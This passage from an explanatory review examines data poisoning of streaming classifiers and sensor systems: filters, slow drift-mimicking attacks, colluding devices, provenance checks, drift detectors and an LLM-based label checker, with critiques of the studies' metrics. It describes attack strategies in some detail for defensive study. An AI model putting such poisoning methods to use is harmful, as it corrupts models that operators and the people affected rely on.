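- If every sample the filter permits pushes the weights away from the attacker's target, no number of poisons can reach the target.
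- If the filter permits small samples that push straight towards the target, the attacker can get close quickly. Each extra digit of precision costs only a fixed number of additional poisons.

A size limit always permits such small samples, so it never stops this attack. The centroid and slab filters can stop it if their thresholds are strict enough and the clean classes lie on the right side of the attacker's target.

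The experiments used breast cancer data with nine measurements per sample, film reviews with 100, and two sets of images with 784 (handwritten 1s and 7s, and photographs of bags and sandals). In the first tests, the attacker saw the whole clean stream, then added 80 to 200 poisoned samples at the end to reverse the classifier's decisions. With loose filter thresholds, the attacks usually came close to a complete reversal. The slab filter did best and could prevent this outcome while keeping 70% to 80% of the clean samples. Koh and colleagues' attack, which had beaten five filters on fixed datasets, did poorly because it ignored the order of the samples.

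The second set of tests gave the attacker less power. Poisons made up 10% of a stream of 400 or 1,000 samples, at random positions, and the attacker did not know which samples would come next. The slab filter was again the most effective. The centroid filter did better than the size limit on three datasets but not on the film reviews, where attacks on weakly defended classifiers caused more errors than there were poisons. The breast cancer classifier had the fewest errors, because clean samples quickly repaired the damage.

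Wang and colleagues explain the difference with two artificial tasks. In both, the size limit is the only defence and there is one poison for every ten clean samples. In the first task, each sample has a single measurement that reveals its class, so the classifier can learn all it needs from any clean sample. The attacker cannot cause errors on more than 10% of the clean samples. In the second, there are 10,000 measurements, and each clean sample provides information about only one, while a poison can damage 1,000 at once. The attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean samples.

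In most of the tests with real data, the error was lowest when the filter kept 70% or 90% of the clean samples. Stricter filters left the classifier too little data to learn from, and looser ones let the attacker shift the classifier too fast. Wang and colleagues did not test a nearest-neighbour filter, and their datasets were not designed to include drift. The results support freezing a well-chosen filter against poisoning, but don't show how much harm freezing does when clean data change.

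### Frozen or adaptive reference data

Suppose the pipe's operators raise the pressure by 0.001 bar a minute, from 5 to 8 bar over 50 hours. A detector with its average frozen at 5 bar starts to reject correct readings once the pressure passes 6 bar. The average-out detector with 1,000 stored readings accepts correct readings throughout the increase, because its average stays less than 1 bar below the current pressure.

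Now suppose the pressure stays at 5 bar, but an attacker makes the sensor report exactly the same rising numbers. The frozen detector rejects the false readings above 6 bar, and the adaptive one accepts them all. No choice of distance, k or threshold can separate the attack from the honest change if the filter uses only this sensor's readings.

Kloft and Laskov suggest a larger window of stored readings as a compromise. This slows the attack, but it slows adaptation to legitimate changes by the same factor. With 1,000 stored readings and the average-out rule, the attacker needs 50 hours to get 9 bar accepted. After a real pressure change from 5 to 5.8 bar, the average closes 63% of the gap in about 17 hours. With 10,000 stored readings, the attack takes 21 days and the same adjustment takes seven. A slower attack gives the defender more time to notice it, but this helps only if someone checks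 the sensor against another source, such as a second gauge or the operators' record of when they changed the pressure.

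## Telling honest change from an attack

The pipe example illustrates a general limit that no better algorithm can remove. If an honest change and an attack produce the same readings and labels with the same probabilities, any filter that uses only the readings and labels will reject both equally often. If it stops 90% of such attacks, it also discards 90% of such honest changes.

If an attack and an honest change produce slightly different data, the filter's rejection rates for the two can differ by at most the total variation distance. This is the largest gap between the probabilities that the attack and the honest change give to any one set of outcomes. If the distance is 0.05, a filter that rejects 1% of honest changes can reject at most 6% of attacks. An attacker who chooses the readings can keep the distance small.

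To do better, the defender needs some further information, t. By Bayes' rule,

odds of an attack after t = odds before t × P(t | attack) / P(t | honest change).

Suppose 1 in 100 such pressure rises is an attack, and the pipe has a second gauge. During an attack, the second gauge stays at 5 bar 95% of the time, because attackers seldom control both. During an honest rise, it stays there 1% of the time, because it sometimes sticks. If the second gauge shows the rise too, the probability of an attack drops to about 1 in 2,000, so the change is almost certainly honest. If it stays at 5 bar, the probability rises only to 49%, which is not enough to prove an attack, because attacks are so much rarer than honest rises.

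### Grouping data by source

A record of which device sent each sample is another source of information. *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues) describes a hypothetical regulator that places sensors around factories to learn how emissions affect air quality. A factory manager could release a harmful chemical beside a sensor on a day when the air is otherwise clean, so that the model learns to treat the chemical as harmless. The sensor would correctly measure air that the manager had tampered with.

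Their defence requires records of origin (provenance) that the attacker cannot forge. Each sensor could sign its readings using tiny physical differences in its own chip, for example. The signature shows where a reading came from, but not whether it is typical. The defender then does the following:

1. Divide the unchecked data into groups with the same origin, such as one device or one factory.
2. For each group, train one model with the group's data and another without it.
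3. Test both models on a trusted set.
4. Remove the whole group if the model without it does better by more than a threshold.

To set the threshold, the defender repeatedly adds a group of trusted samples to the training data and records how much the test result changes. Baracaldo and colleagues ran 20 such trials and set the threshold at the average change plus one standard deviation. If the effects of honest groups follow a bell curve, about 16% of them exceed that threshold, so a defender with ten honest devices should expect to reject the data from one or two. A higher threshold would reject fewer honest groups but let more poisoned ones through.

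Grouping samples by device makes poisons easier to find because 100 poisons change a model much more than one does. A tight cluster of poisons can defeat a neighbour search, but clustering doesn't hide them here if they all come from one device. Grouping also saves computation. If ten devices have each sent 100 samples, the defender tests ten groups instead of 1,000 samples.

In the first experiment, ten honest devices supplied 1,000 artificial samples and two dishonest devices supplied 200 poisoned ones. The defence needed at least 100 trusted samples to do better than no defence. With 380, the final model was nearly as accurate as one trained without any of the poisoned samples. In another experiment, the defender had 300 trusted samples and ten devices supplied 100 samples each. The defence still improved accuracy when seven of the ten devices were dishonest. But the three honest devices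 supplied only 300 samples, so the defender would have had about as much clean data by training on the trusted set alone. Baracaldo and colleagues did not test this.

They also designed a version that needs no trusted data. It sets aside part of every group for testing, but leaves out a group's own samples when judging that group, so that no device can influence its own evaluation. On handwritten 0s and 4s, it helped when less than 25% of the data was poisoned, but at 25% it did no better than having no defence.

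None of these tests involved drift. If a new occupant with different heating preferences moves in, the new labels may make the model perform worse on an old trusted set, and the method would then remove an honest device. The method also does not check the records for changes that appear in every device at once, which are more likely to come from the weather than from an attack on one sensor.

### Colluding devices and a compromised trusted set

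Two devices that send false data can shield each other from detection when the defender has no trusted data. Baracaldo and colleagues simulated 200 legitimate samples, each with one measurement and a label of 0 or 1. The true boundary between the labels was at 0. Device A then added 40 samples at 5 and device B added 40 at 2.5, all falsely labelled 0. Training on half of the data moved the boundary to 4.54.

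When the defender tests device A, the model scores 89% with A's data and 78% without it. Removing A's data moves the boundary back towards its true position, so the model no longer agrees with B's false labels, and the test counts each disagreement as an error. The defender therefore keeps A. Device B can also place samples so that removing an honest device seems to improve the model.

In this simulation, the method could still identify device B, so Baracaldo and colleagues propose rechecking the other devices whenever the verdict on one changes. With 100 devices, this could take up to about 10,000 tests instead of 100, although testing the most suspicious devices first would reduce the number. The remedy also works only if at least one of the colluding devices can be detected on its own.

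Baracaldo and colleagues assume that the trusted set is clean, and did not test what happens when an attacker controls one of its sources. Suppose the trusted set has 100 readings. Only eight are honest readings from the conditions that the attacker wants the model to misjudge, and nine are false readings for those same conditions, supplied by a trusted sensor that the attacker controls. If models trained with and without the attacker's poisons both get the other 83 readings right, the first scores 92% and the second scores 91%. The defender therefore keeps the poisons, even though 91% of the trusted set is honest.

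Signatures would not prevent this, because the compromised sensor signs its false readings correctly. The defender could instead require several independently supervised sources for every condition that matters, but rare conditions may not have that many.

### Drift detectors that resist poisoning

A drift detector monitors a data stream and signals when the model needs replacing. Many detectors look for a rise in the classifier's errors, which poisoned samples can cause as easily as an honest change. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, use the term "adversarial concept drift" for a change faked by an attacker. It can make a system adapt when nothing has changed, or slow its adaptation to a real change. It can also waste experts' time, because the false samples look new and worth labelling.

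Some poisoning attacks insert separate corrupted samples, while others insert a coherent false pattern. Outlier filters may catch some of the separate samples, but a coherent pattern can avoid these filters, just as a tight group of poisoned samples avoids a nearest-neighbour search.

Korycki and Krawczyk accept that nobody can know in advance whether a change is honest. Their detector relies instead on the assumption that honest drift will become more and more common as the stream continues, while attacks will come in bursts that make up a small part of the data.

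The detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that compresses each sample and its label and then tries to reconstruct them. If the stream changes, the reconstructions get worse. The detector works in three steps:

1. Average the reconstruction error over a batch of 25 to 100 samples.
2. Fit a line to the recent averages to find their trend.
3. Test whether the earlier trend helps to predict the later one, and signal drift if it does not.

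Two additions protect the detector from poisoned data. One limits how much samples with unusually large errors can change the network, and the other switches off inputs that look like noise during training. A few strange samples should therefore have little effect on the network, but a lasting change in the data should still affect it.

Korycki and Krawczyk compared this detector with five others on 12 streams of one to ten million samples each, including readings from sensors in an Intel laboratory. Every detector controlled the same type of classifier. In one set of tests, they gave 5% to 25% of the samples a random false label. In the other, they inserted 10 to 100 artificial patterns of 250 samples each.

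The new detector ranked first on all 12 streams against random label flips, and its classifier never lost accuracy sharply, even at 25% poisoning. With the older detectors, accuracy often fell close to that of random guessing. On the Intel readings, the new detector scored 0.69 against label flips, while the best of the others scored 0.49. Against false patterns, the scores were 0.65 and 0.32.

These scores are hard to interpret. The measure, Relative Loss of Robustness, is defined as the share of performance lost under attack, so lower values should be better, but the paper treats higher values as better. With five levels of attack, the printed formula also cannot give an average above 0.2, yet some scores reach 0.95. The scores may show the share of performance that survived, but only their ranking is safe to use.

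The attacks also fit the detector's assumption, because even 100 false patterns contain only 25,000 samples, 2.5% of the shortest stream and about 1% of the Intel readings. The attacker did not adapt to the detector. In the pipe example, every new reading is false and the change lasts for days, so by this detector's standard it would look like honest drift.

### What alarm counts show about poisoning

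If poisoning reliably changed the number of drift alarms, that number could be used to detect an attack. In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) provide some evidence from the network traffic of IoT devices. (AutoML is software that automates the choice and tuning of models.) They poisoned the training data of five stream classifiers, either by mislabelling samples or by adding random noise of up to 10% of each feature's range. The drift detector EDDM then raised an alarm when a classifier's errors came closer together.

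The table gives the number of alarms for classifiers without added defence. The percentages are the shares of training samples that the researchers poisoned.

| Classifier | Flips, 0% | Flips, 40% | Flips, 100% | Noise, 0% | Noise, 40% | Noise, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 13 | 13 | 10 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 13 | 13 | 10 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Leveraging bagging | 0 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
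| Streaming random patches | 2 | 5 | 7 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Adaptive random forest | 13 | 3 | 10 | 13 | 0 | 4 |

Flipping 40% of the labels raised the number of alarms from 0 to 15 for one classifier and lowered it from 13 to 3 for another. Chance or differences between runs may explain much of this. Without poisoning, streaming random patches had 2 alarms in one run and 13 in the other, a bigger difference than label flips produced for that classifier at any poisoning rate.

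Nwokoye and colleagues also checked whether the alarms coincided with poisoned samples. In the label-flip tests, none did, even when all the training labels were false. With every label false, any alarm on a training sample would have coincided with a poisoned one, so the alarms probably came from other data. The lack of overlap is therefore weak evidence about the detector.

The accuracy figures for the Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as samples arrive, also need care, because the tree may have been predicting the larger class every time. Its accuracy was 0.942 both without poisons and with 40% of the labels flipped. A model that always predicts the larger class would get the same result if that class made up 94.2% of the test data. Its precision, weighted by class size, would be about 0.942², which matches the reported 0.888, allowing for rounding. Flipping 40% of the labels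 leaves the larger class in the majority, so that model's predictions wouldn't change. When the researchers flipped every label, accuracy fell to 0.058, the score for always predicting the smaller class.

### Second instruments and physical limits

A second instrument provides information that the first one's readings cannot. Suppose two pressure gauges on the pipe each have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 bar, and the defender raises an alarm if they differ by more than 0.5 bar. If the pressure really rises from 5 to 8 bar, both gauges rise together. If an attacker raises one gauge's readings by 0.001 bar a minute, the gap reaches 0.5 bar after a little over eight hours. On its own, the adaptive detector would have followed the false readings for all 50 hours.

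If two gauges that should agree do not, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which one or why. A gauge that gradually loses its calibration causes the same alarm as an attack. The cause may not matter much for a training filter, since readings from a badly calibrated gauge should not enter the training set either. With three gauges, the defender can use the middle reading, which stays close to the truth if at most one gauge is wrong. But if all three send their readings through the same gateway, an attacker who controls it can change them together.

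Physical limits can sometimes replace a second gauge. If the pump cannot produce more than 7 bar, a reading of 8 is false however gradually it arrived, although a false reading of 6.9 would still pass. Comparing readings from different instruments is a stricter check. If a tank has a base of 2 square metres and its inflow exceeds its outflow by 0.1 cubic metres a minute, the level must rise by 5 centimetres a minute. To fake a different level, the attacker would have to change at least one flow reading to match. A leak would also break this relation, so someone still has to investigate the cause of a mismatch.

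Bugeja and Persson point out in *A Data-Centric Anomaly-Based Detection System for Interactive Machine Learning Setups* that methods based on such relations tend to assume a closed environment whose components are all known. This assumption is realistic for a tank, but less so for a campus where people bring their own devices.

### Holding data back

Another option is to store new readings without training on them until someone has checked them. Waiting helps only if independent evidence arrives in the meantime, such as an inspection report, a confirmed label or a reading from another gauge. Nobody can measure a past pressure later, so the defender must arrange the independent record in advance.

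If 1% of the stored readings are false, as in the slow attack on the neighbour filter, an inspector needs about 300 random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one. It is more efficient to check the readings that would extend the range the filter accepts. In that attack, all 25 false readings lay outside the original range.

When the change is honest, the delay leaves the model out of date. With weekly checks and one reading a minute, it may lag by as many as 10,080 readings. The system can still use the held readings to show the current pressure, as long as it keeps them out of both the training set and the filter's reference data.

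### A test with false user feedback

Users can also poison the training data. In 2022, Bugeja and Persson tested a detector for false feedback in a campus room with a camera, a climate sensor, smart lighting and a phone app. People used the app to label what was happening in the room, such as silence, a meeting or a gathering, and the system learned from their labels. The detector examined the activity log, which the researchers assumed an attacker could not alter. Its inputs included the time of day and who sent the label.

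Bugeja and Persson's dataset had 600 records for one month, some from the room and some from a simulator. They marked feedback as an anomaly if it reported a meeting or gathering before 08:00 or after 19:00, or if it came from anyone other than two regular users. They then trained five classifiers on labelled examples, with 35% of the training data poisoned.

A random forest was right 98% of the time, compared with 70% for a k-nearest-neighbour classifier. All five reported accuracies are multiples of 1/43, which suggests that the test set had only 43 records and the random forest made one mistake. The nearest-neighbour classifier may have done poorly because the researchers turned categories such as user names into numbers, which can make one user seem closer to a second than to a third for no reason.

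This result shows that a classifier can learn a simple rule about time and identity. Bugeja and Persson acknowledge that ordinary programmed rules could have found the same anomalies. They removed the numerical sensor readings before training, so the detector did not check a label such as "meeting" against evidence from the room.

A legitimate evening meeting or a new employee would look suspicious under the same rule. The extra information helps only while normal habits stay the same, so drift is a problem for the detector too. Bugeja and Persson plan to have an expert decide whether an alarm is false, which would provide evidence from outside the log.

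### Asking a language model

A language model adds general knowledge, such as what accelerometer readings of walking usually look like. Mithsara and colleagues tested whether this knowledge is enough to find and correct false activity labels. They sent short stretches of labelled sensor readings to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini, and asked each model to act as an expert and reason step by step. If a model flagged a label as false, it had to suggest the right activity.

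The readings came from MotionSense, HHAR and WISDM, three public datasets of people wearing or carrying sensors. Each dataset has six activities, so a true label can be replaced with a false one in 30 ways, and the scores appear to be based on one case of each. In the table, the first figure is the share of false labels that the model detected without seeing any examples. The second is the share of those detected labels for which it named the right activity.

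| Model | MotionSense | HHAR | WISDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 90% / 20% | 83% / 28% | 97% / 13% |
| GPT-4 | 100% / 97% | 97% / 90% | 100% / 83% |
| Gemini | 90% / 26% | 93% / 32% | 97% / 16% |

With one correct example of each activity, every score rose to at least 93%. With three examples, all three models got 100% for both detection and correction on every dataset. (The detailed results for one example don't quite match the summary. GPT-4 and Gemini both corrected one "upstairs" recording to "walking", but the summary still gives them 100%.)

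The detection scores have a serious weakness because Mithsara and colleagues showed the models only false labels. A program that called every label false would also have scored 100%. The study therefore did not measure false alarms, the most important figure for telling honest changes from attacks. The correction scores are more informative because a model has to choose the right activity. Even so, a perfect result on 30 cases is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%.

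The study trained a k-nearest-neighbour classifier on 40,915 labelled samples of each activity and put false labels only in the test data, so it did not test a nearest-neighbour filter on poisoned training data. The classifier matched GPT-4's 100% for correction on MotionSense and HHAR but scored only 63% on WISDM, which is the only basis for ranking it below GPT-4 on quality.

Even that gap probably comes from how the researchers calculated the score. The classifier was at least 99% accurate on every WISDM activity. Each test segment contained one activity, and the researchers seem to have averaged over every label the classifier predicted, including labels that never occurred. If it classified 498 of 500 samples correctly and gave the other two the same wrong label, its accuracy would be 99.6%, but this average would be only about 50%. Several other results follow the same pattern.

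Mithsara and colleagues did not test genuine drift either, although they describe their method as adaptable. All three datasets were fixed, and they did not compare performance before and after a change. To reach its best results, the method also needs a small set of trusted examples, like the samples an expert verifies for SAGE. These examples can go out of date. A person recovering from an injury, for instance, may walk in a way that matches neither the examples nor the model's general knowledge.

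The language models were also slow. With three examples per activity, GPT-4 took an average of 21 seconds for each MotionSense request, compared with about 0.01 seconds for the nearest-neighbour classifier. Each request covered two seconds of movement (100 readings at 50 a second), so checking an hour of data one request at a time would take more than ten hours. GPT-4 could keep up on WISDM, because it took 12 seconds for a request that covered 25 seconds of movement. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old models, so these times are a poor guide to newer ones.

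Sending movement data to an outside company also has a privacy cost, which Mithsara and colleagues describe with a formula but did not measure. If each request has a probability p of interception, the chance that someone intercepts at least one of m requests is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

At one request every two seconds, 16 hours of wear would take 28,800 requests. If p were one in a million, the chance of at least one leak would be about 3% in a day and 58% in a month. The formula covers only interception, but the company running the model also receives all the data. A small model on the wearer's phone would avoid sending the company that data, and Mithsara and colleagues suggest it for future work.
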